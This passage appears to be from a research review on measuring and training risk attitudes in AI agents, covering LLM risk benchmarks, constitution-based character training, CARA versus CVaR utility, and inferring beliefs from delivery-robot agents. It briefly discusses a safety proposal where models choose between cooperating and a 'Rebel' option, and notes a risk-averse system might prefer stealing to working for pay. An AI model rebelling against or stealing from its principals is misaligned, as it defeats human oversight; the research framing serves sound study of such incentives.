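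What a "Cooperate" answer reveals depends on how the benchmark marks it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, print one of its medium-stakes questions. The model has $70,000 in the bank and chooses between two options:

- **Option A:** an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000.
- **Option B:** a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

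On average A gains $14,280 and B gains $678,800, so a risk-neutral agent picks B. The answer key lists A. At k = 0.01, the certainty equivalents are losses of $69,803 for A and $69,849 for B. The difference of about $45 comes entirely from the chances of loss, which are 14% for A and 22% for B. With sums this large, the utility function is so flat that the size of the gains doesn't matter.

Many other risk attitudes also lead to A. An agent with any k above about 0.000024, which is 1/400 of the target, would choose A. So would an agent that maximises CVaR at any level α between 0.14 and 0.23. The rule "take whichever option is less likely to end badly" also picks A, without using a utility function. This rule fails at low stakes, because a CARA agent should take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. But a network could weigh small sums properly and fall back on the rule for very large ones.

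The errors are just as ambiguous. After supervised training, the model still chose "Rebel" about 30% of the time. A utility function that follows the target up to $100 and then continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network's output would, gives the right choice on every training gamble. But it ranks a 50% chance of $100,000 above a 90% chance of $300, while the target function ranks them the other way around. The model avoided "Rebel" about 70% of the time, which suggests that it didn't simply extrapolate like this, but what it learned instead is unclear.

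### Describing a character instead of showing answers

A model trained on benchmark questions may learn something about those questions rather than a general risk attitude. Dhoot and colleagues therefore kept the benchmark's format out of training. They wrote a short "constitution" of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", along with the CARA function and its coefficient. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions. The student answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions under uncertainty, none of which was a two-option menu with numerical odds, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's.

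They did this with twelve versions of the constitution on two Qwen and two Gemma models. For comparison, they trained the same models on the benchmark's low-stakes questions, using 1,000 worked answers or 600 preference pairs. On the original benchmark the character-trained models were competitive with these baselines. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the test in five ways:

- They buried the decision inside a larger piece of work.
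- They required the model to act through a software tool instead of naming an option.
- They replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely".
- They removed the menu and let the model divide a budget freely.
- They offered gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent.

On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained student made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over the four changes of format, compared with 46% to 57% for the baselines. When the format had no menu, the baselines often filled in their familiar answer template and put the whole budget on the gamble, which is strong evidence that part of what they had learned was tied to the format. The character-training figures are for the best of twelve students, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

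On the Gemma models, the baselines did as well or better. All four models followed the constitution when it was in their instructions. In training, the Gemma students came close to their teachers after a slow start of about two million tokens, while the Qwen students improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs. Yet the students that best kept the attitude when the format changed were Qwen models, the opposite of what scores on the original test would suggest.

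The fifth change tests the degree of risk aversion. A model that always takes the safer option passes most tests of the other kind but fails this one. The larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious on every one of these questions, so it had learned to be careful but not to the degree set by k = 0.01. This error also matters for the safety proposal, because, as Forethought notes, an overly risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

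Training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly, though nobody had targeted that preference. A language model's risk attitude may therefore not be a separate trait that an observer can measure while everything else stays fixed.

### When the stakes rise

Most deployed models have had no such training but still have risk attitudes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured these attitudes in November 2026 by finding certainty equivalents. They offered a model a choice between an even-odds gamble and a sure amount, varied the sure amount, and asked each question 50 times. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model switches from one option to the other.

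In one game the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. GPT-5.6's figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model can switch to the sure amount anywhere between 9 and 10.

Newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models are both steadier and closer to risk neutrality because they calculate the average, which is the same however someone words the question. Older models moved closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, which fits this explanation.

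Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Its certainty equivalent varied by 0.312 tokens between repeated runs, compared with less than 0.04 for three other leading models, and moved by up to 1.46 tokens when the presentation changed. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's results section describes it as the most stable.

A risk attitude that was steady in one game didn't stay steady at larger sums. In a second experiment, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. The *risk premium* is the share of the average that a model gives up for certainty.

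| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | within 4% of 0 |

An observer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only at $10 would have called it risk-neutral. Qwen3-8B stayed close to neutral throughout, which is consistent with its 2% rate of cooperation before Zhang and colleagues trained it.

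Neither simple attitude describes Claude Sonnet 5. A CARA function fitted to its 10% premium has k ≈ 0.08 and predicts a 50% premium at $10 million. CVaR fitted to the same 10% premium has α ≈ 0.83 and predicts that the premium stays at 10%, because CVaR scales with the stakes. The measured premium at $10 million is 24%. To match it, the observer would have to cut k by a factor of more than 300,000 or lower α to about 0.68.

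Why the premium rises is unclear. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people, who also become more cautious as stakes grow, or that safety training taught them to be more careful at higher stakes. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty raised risk aversion. This gives the second idea some support because it explains why a model is cautious, but it does not by itself explain why that caution grows with the sums.

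### Concave utility or aversion to the tail

Under CARA, a form of *concave utility*, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the agent weights outcomes by their probabilities. A CVaR agent values every dollar equally and ignores outcomes outside its tail. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that their method doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it puts on extra money. Gambles with even odds are also a poor test of strong tail aversion, because a CVaR agent values them at their lower payoff for every α up to 0.5.

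The two attitudes can look alike on a single gamble. At α = 0.8, the CVaR agent values a coin flip for $100 at (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100)/0.8 = $37.50, and the CARA agent values it at $38, so both take a sure $40 instead.

The following pair of choices tells them apart:

1. The agent chooses between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100.
2. The experimenter first tosses a separate coin. Heads pays $100 whatever the agent chose, and tails gives it the option it picked from the same two. The agent has to choose before the toss.

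In the second choice, the cautious option pays $40 or $100 with equal odds, and the bold option pays $100 with 75% probability and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises average utility makes the same choice both times, whatever its utility function, because the extra coin adds the same amount to both options' average utility and halves the difference between them. The CVaR agent switches to the bold option, because it now rates the cautious option at (0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 100)/0.8 = $62.50 and the bold one at (0.55 × 100)/0.8 = $68.75.

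With these prizes, the switch occurs for any α between about 0.42 and 0.83. A more risk-averse agent switches only if the gamble is less likely to fail. At α = 0.1, the agent prefers a sure $60 to a 95% chance of $100, which it rates at $50. Adding the coin raises the gamble's rating to $75 and leaves the sure option's at $60, so the agent then prefers the gamble.

Raising the stakes is a tempting shortcut, but it separates CARA from CVaR without separating concave utility from tail aversion. A third agent, with utility w^0.72, also values the flip for $100 at about $38, and like the CVaR agent it values any flip at the same fraction of its prize:

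| Agent | Sure $40 or flip for $100 | The same with the extra coin | Sure $1,000 or flip for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, k = 0.01 | sure amount | cautious option | sure amount |
| Utility w^0.72 | sure amount | cautious option | flip |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | sure amount | bold option | flip |

The difference matters for the safety proposal because a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 would have no reason to accept the $394. It considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, and either a 49% chance of no payment or a 50% chance of a failed rebellion is enough to account for all of them. Forethought prefers CARA to theories that reweight probabilities by rank, including CVaR, partly because CARA agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so no sequence of trades can exploit them in the usual ways. But training a model on CARA-based answers doesn't guarantee that it learns concave utility, since it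 could learn any risk attitude that agrees with those answers.

### When the model doubts the offer

If the model accepts the odds the researcher states, only its risk attitude has to be inferred, but it may not accept them. The RiskAverseOOD prompts tell models to read the largest sums as quantities of resources, because models otherwise object that such sums are far larger than the world economy.

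Doubt about whether one offer will be paid can look like risk aversion. Suppose a risk-neutral model must choose between a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $1 million. If it fully trusts the first offer but thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone would pay the million if it won, it values the options at $900 and $500 and chooses the safer one. As in the bridge example, different combinations of belief and risk attitude can explain the same choice, even though the prompt states the odds.

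If an agent doubts both offers equally and a broken promise pays nothing, the doubt doesn't change its choice if it maximises average utility, but can if it is tail-averse. At α = 0.1, a tail-averse agent that expects the experimenter to break one promise in five values both the "sure" $40 and the coin flip at zero, so it is indifferent between them.

Doubt about the offers can't easily explain all of Zhang and colleagues' result, because the untrained model faced the same enormous sums and nearly always chose "Rebel". But training could have changed how the model treats implausible promises as well as how it treats risk. Forethought expects future systems to be good at spotting fake offers and recommends paying them real money in training. It also warns that developers control nearly everything a system sees, which gives the system a reason to distrust genuine offers too.

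Mikaelson and colleagues found that framing can greatly affect models' choices. When they told models that the tokens would determine a real consequence, such as extra computing power or money for a person, 20 of 42 valid comparisons changed reliably, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Claude Opus 5 also valued the 20-token gamble less when playing for a human (7.98 tokens) than when playing for itself (9.10 tokens). It may be more cautious with other people's tokens, or it may believe that people are cautious and act on their behalf, and either would produce the same switching point.

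### Language models trained on CVaR itself

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to improve its worst responses. For each prompt, the model generates several responses and a separate network scores them, for example for harmfulness. Training improves the average score of the worst fraction α of responses. The same model takes α as an input, so a user can set how cautious it is.

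The model was trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. At α = 0.2, which it had never trained on, the worst fifth of its responses averaged 8.54 on a safety score where higher is better. A model trained with an earlier method for exactly that level scored 8.58, and one trained for α = 0.9 scored 5.57. An untrained model given the desired level in its prompt scored 0.98.

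A theorem supports this interpolation. If the model scores within ε of the best possible at the trained levels of α, it scores within ε + 2Lh of the best possible at every level between them, where h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels and L limits how fast the score can change with α. The bound on L grows as the smallest α falls, so the guarantee is weakest for very cautious models.

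Only the level was new in these tests. The main experiments trained and tested on the same three benchmarks, so they don't show whether the caution extends to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An earlier paper, *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), compared models on the least favourable prompts and found that the risk-averse one scored best, but those prompts came from the tail of the same distribution.

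The risk in this kind of training also comes from a different source, the model's own sampling, which may produce a good response to a prompt one time and a harmful one the next. The model can reduce this risk without having any belief about the odds of events in the world. A model that has learned to avoid its own worst responses might or might not take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, since its training never involved a gamble of that kind.

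## How can an observer predict such an agent better?

The observer can't predict the robot's turn in the square because they are uncertain about both its beliefs and its attitude to risk. More access to the robot can reduce both uncertainties. An observer may have only a log of its past choices, or may also be able to offer it new choices, place it in a simulator or read its network. Developers can also train in several environments or with more random exploration, but that produces a different robot from the one already on the streets.

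### Getting more out of a log

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go beyond averages and use a log to infer a whole distribution of rewards for each state and action. In terms of losses, their algorithm starts from a guess about the loss distributions and alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a rival policy to do as well as possible under the current guess. The observer fixes the tail measure for this step in advance, usually CVaR at α = 0.05.
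2. It compares the rival's total losses with the logged agent's, quantile by quantile, and adjusts the guess to shrink any advantage the rival has.

If the rival has no advantage at any quantile, the agent's distribution is said to have *first-order stochastic dominance* over the rival's.

In a small grid with one reliable goal and one variable goal, a risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The algorithm located both goals and recovered how variable the goal was that the agent usually avoided. A Bayesian method that matches only averages missed the variability. On a simulated running robot with rare penalties for high speed, the learned policy scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a policy that copied the expert's actions.

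But the recovered spread depends on the assumed α. Suppose a robot is indifferent between a trip that always takes 22 minutes and a road whose travel times are normally distributed with an average of 14 minutes. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of a normal distribution is 2.06 standard deviations above its average, so the road's standard deviation must be 3.9 minutes. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is only 0.80 standard deviations above the average, so the same indifference implies a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Wu and colleagues claim only to recover a distribution compatible with the log under their assumptions, and they leave learning the tail measure to future work. The algorithm's data also cover only logged states, so any losses it assigns to the square are extrapolations.

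### Asking better questions

An observer who can set the choices the robot faces can pick informative ones. Singh and colleagues' algorithm narrows the risk envelope with one cut per observed choice, but many cuts remove no new distributions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this waste by choosing the next disturbance, such as whether a car in front brakes.

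The direction of a cut depends only on the losses under the different disturbances, so a program can estimate it before the agent acts. For each disturbance it could cause, the program samples random actions for the agent and calculates the directions of the resulting cuts. It scores the disturbance higher the more these directions differ from those of earlier useful cuts, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. It then picks a disturbance with probability proportional to e raised to its score.

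In the earlier street example, the cut came from losses of 1.44 on a dry street, 23.04 on an icy one and 0 for a cancelled order. After that cut, a similar street with losses of 4, 16 and 0 scores −0.98. A street with losses of 1, 1 and 20 scores 0.55, so the program is about 4.6 times as likely to steer the robot to it as to the similar street. An observer could also use such a street to learn how the robot weighs a cancellation, as long as the robot's speed affects the loss.

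Chen and colleagues compared their method with the original on six randomly generated systems, with 30 runs of each method per system. Their method converged faster on average and varied less between runs, mainly because the original was sometimes very slow. They also had people follow a simulated car, but only checked afterwards which manoeuvres their method would have chosen. At the most informative moment, it would have made the car accelerate with 42% probability, hardly more than the 40% in the fixed schedule they used, so this test adds little evidence. The method also assumes that the agent's envelope stays the same throughout the questioning.

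Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start from a finite list of candidates, each combining a loss function with a risk attitude, such as a weighted mix of the average and a CVaR. The observer sets the probabilities of the outcomes, and the agent knows them. They prove that if there are at least three possible losses, then for any two candidates on the list, some set of probabilities makes them choose differently. With only two possible losses, no candidate ever strictly prefers the option with the higher chance of the worse loss.

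After each answer, the method calculates every candidate's *regret*, which is how much worse the agent's choice is than the best option by that candidate's standards. A candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−k × total regret), where k sets how quickly the observer learns. For the next question, the observer takes the two candidates with the most weight and looks for probabilities under which each one's best option has high regret by the other's standards. The observer could instead average over many pairs of candidates.

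In one experiment with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and both ways of designing questions were much faster. In another, the agent's true level, α = 0.76, was not on the list, and the nearest levels were 0.74 and 0.78. With designed questions, the method eventually settled on the closest candidate. An observer who looked only at the final weights would be confident in a slightly wrong answer, and the error could be much larger with a shorter list.

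### One question for three robots

Cheng and colleagues also proved that if the losses are known, a single question with enough options can separate every risk attitude on a list. The three delivery robots that rated the simplified bridge at 12 minutes make a good test case. Suppose each has learned that a certain lamp lights up on 10% of trips, and the observer offers three routes:

- **Route A** always takes 11 minutes.
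- **Route B** takes 5 minutes, or 25 if the lamp lights up.
- **Route C** takes no time, or 60 minutes if the lamp lights up.

| Robot | Believed probability of a blocked bridge | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.05 | 11 | 13 | 24 | A |
| α = 0.5 | 0.10 | 11 | 9 | 12 | B |
| α = 1 | 0.20 | 11 | 7 | 6 | C |

If the robot is one of these three, a single choice therefore reveals both its α and its belief about the bridge. Without the list, an observer who sees it choose route B learns only that α is between 1/3 and 0.8. The bridge's rating fixes the ratio of the robot's believed probability of a block to α at 0.2, so that probability is between about 7% and 16%.

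The inference also depends on the robot's belief about the lamp. If the robot at α = 0.5 thinks the lamp lights up on only 5% of trips, it rates route B at 7 minutes and route C at 6, so it takes route C. The observer then mistakes it for the risk-neutral robot.

With the weights described above, one answer counts for much less. If the observer divides all losses by 60 and sets k = 4, as in the experiments, the agent's choice of route B raises the weight of α = 0.5 only from 33% to 36%. A small k may protect the observer against the agent's occasional mistakes, but it requires many more questions.

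### Placing the agent where it doesn't go

With a simulator, the observer can start the robot in the square and watch which way it turns. Witty and colleagues recommend simulators with adjustable settings because they can produce states that no route leads to. The observer can add a third exit that takes a fixed time, and change that time between runs to measure how the robot rates each turn. This would settle whether the robot expects 40 minutes on the left and 50 on the right or the reverse. The observer still couldn't separate the robot's beliefs from its risk aversion, since each rating depends on both.

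If the agent minimises the CVaR of the whole trip, the observer also has to set the loss the agent has already accumulated and the threshold it is using. In the earlier junction example, such an agent took the gamble when it arrived from the depot. If the observer starts a new trip at the junction, the same agent takes the certain delay, as a per-step agent would. An observer who didn't set the loss and threshold to match real trips would predict the wrong choice for them.

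Resets can also provide evidence about states the observer hasn't thought to test. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents from 40 starting positions. It then tested them from new positions that were reachable during training, and in new layouts that were not. Agents that acted optimally in more of the reachable states did better in both tests. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests this is because a network trained on many states that call for the same action is more likely to ignore irrelevant differences between them, such as the background colour.

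The robot mustn't learn during these tests. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how these unintended changes in values and actions feed into each other as training continues. If the robot keeps learning while it explores the square, its choices at the fork may change too, so the observer would no longer be measuring the original robot.

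The observer can solve this by testing a copy of the robot with its weights frozen, but that copy can't learn the odds of a new lamp. If the observer trains it further to teach it those odds, they should measure its rating of the bridge again before combining the two results.

### Plans and simulations

A single reset shows the robot's next action, but predicting a whole trip also requires predicting the states it will pass through. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two ways of doing this in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. One uses the agent's internal computations, and the other runs the agent in a learned model of the game and records what it does.

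One study tested how well a predictor could forecast agents' next five actions on unseen levels, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before it moves, a predictor that saw only the current state and action was right 40% of the time. Adding the future that MuZero had examined most often raised this to 87%. For two agents that don't explicitly search, adding the values inside the network helped only moderately.

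Running those two agents in the learned model worked even better than reading the plans of agents that search, because the model was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues then made the models worse by shrinking the network, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the player up to one step from its true position. Plan-based predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy. An agent can follow a plan based on a poor model, but in a poor simulation it may see states unlike any it knows and act differently than it would in the real game.

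They also predicted whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen tile painted blue. For the two agents that don't explicitly search, internal values didn't help, probably because the tile didn't affect the reward and the agents ignored it. With poor models, neither plans nor simulation was consistently better at this task. The observer should therefore check that the robot's network represents what they want to predict.

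Simulation is the natural choice for the delivery robot because its quantile network makes no explicit plan, but a model learned from the robot's logs is likely to be least reliable in the square. An observer can first test the model on familiar streets. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) compares an agent's actions, including its mistakes, in a generated world with those in the real one at each step. Agreement on familiar streets doesn't guarantee agreement in the square. Simplifying the model can create another problem. *AI in a vat* (2025) found that the most compact models for testing agents can use "quasi-probabilities", from which an observer can't sample a simulated trip.

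### Reading beliefs from the network

If the robot uses a quantile network, the observer can combine the network's outputs with the robot's choices to narrow down its α. Suppose the outputs for the original bridge match the true distribution. If the robot takes a 22-minute detour but crosses the bridge when the detour takes 30 minutes, its α must be between 0.2 and 1/3. The observer can then apply this range to the outputs for the square. If no α fits all the choices, the robot doesn't rank its actions by CVaR in each state, or it uses something other than these outputs.

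In other networks, the observer first has to find the beliefs. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on a Sokoban agent with no explicit model of the game. For each square, they could read whether the agent would step onto it and from which direction, and where it would push a box.

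Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's internal activity to see whether it used these plans. In specially made levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for a direction leading towards the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random patterns. Getting the agent to push a box along a longer route worked in only 56% to 81% of cases. They also show examples of plans in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or walls that appear during play.

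In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's apparent mistakes made sense given its beliefs. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal on a grid it could see in full. The researchers used a probe to recover the model's internal map of the grid and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map.

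The recovered maps were blurred, often placing the agent or the goal in several neighbouring cells. When Arghal and colleagues considered several possible positions instead of only the most likely one, the maps explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. Part of this gain probably comes from having more maps, since a move is more likely to be right on at least one of ten maps than on any particular one. Changing the agent's internal activity affected its moves only when they changed all the layers at once, so it remains unclear how the agent uses the information the probe reads.

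Researchers disagree about how much behavioural tests alone can show. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests, but stricter tests showed that their world models were much less coherent than they had seemed. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* objects that a model may fail a test that doesn't draw out its full abilities. The claim that a model lacks a robust world model therefore needs evidence from the model's internals, or evidence that the test did draw out those abilities.

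The objection has some experimental support. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) found that prompt wording affected models' scores, although people did better than the models of the time under every wording. But knowledge that an agent doesn't use is of little help in predicting its actions. A robot could have an accurate map of the square in its network and still rank its turns by outputs that don't depend on the map. The observer needs evidence from behaviour or interventions that the robot acts on what a probe finds, and should allow that the robot might use different information in a new situation.

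### Predicting a set of actions

Several combinations of belief and α may still fit the evidence. A prediction that reflects this uncertainty includes every action that is optimal under at least one of them.

Suppose the robot rated the simplified bridge at 12 minutes and chose route B in the lamp test, so its α is between 1/3 and 0.8. It then moves to the district with the new bridge, where the forecast probability of a block is 30%. Its rating of that bridge is 60 × 0.3/α minutes, which is between 22.5 and 54 minutes. Before the lamp test, the possible range was 18 to 60 minutes.

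The observer should widen this range if the new bridge is unlike those in the data, because the robot's own estimate may differ from the forecast. If the estimate could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, the rating is between 18.75 and 60 minutes. If it could be from 20% to 40%, the lower limit falls to 15:

| Detour (minutes) | Robot accepts the 30% forecast | Estimate within 5 points of it | Estimate within 10 points of it |
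|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | detour | detour | either |
| 20 | detour | either | either |
| 30 | either | either | either |
| 57 | bridge | either | either |
| 65 | bridge | bridge | bridge |

To choose the margin, the observer can leave some known bridges out of the analysis, predict the robot's choices there, and see how wide the margin must be for the predictions to hold. The bridges least like the others are the most useful to leave out. For a bridge more unusual than any of them, the observer should say that the margin is a guess.

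For a 20-minute detour, a complete prediction might read: "The robot will take the detour if it accepts the 30% forecast. If its own estimate could be as low as 25%, we can't rule out either route. This assumes that it ranks routes by CVaR and believed that the lamp lights up on 10% of trips."

"Either" means the observer abstains, since there are only two routes. With more routes, a set of several actions can still be useful because it can rule out others, such as taking a 70-minute road.

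When the observer has to abstain, it can use the set of explanations to choose its next question. For a 30-minute detour and an accepted forecast, the prediction depends on whether α is above or below 0.6. The observer can offer the robot a choice between a certain 10-minute delay and a one-hour delay that occurs only if the lamp lights up. The robot would rate these equally at α = 0.6, so if it takes the certain delay, it will also take the detour. This holds even if the robot believes only half of each stated probability, because the error affects both decisions in the same proportion.
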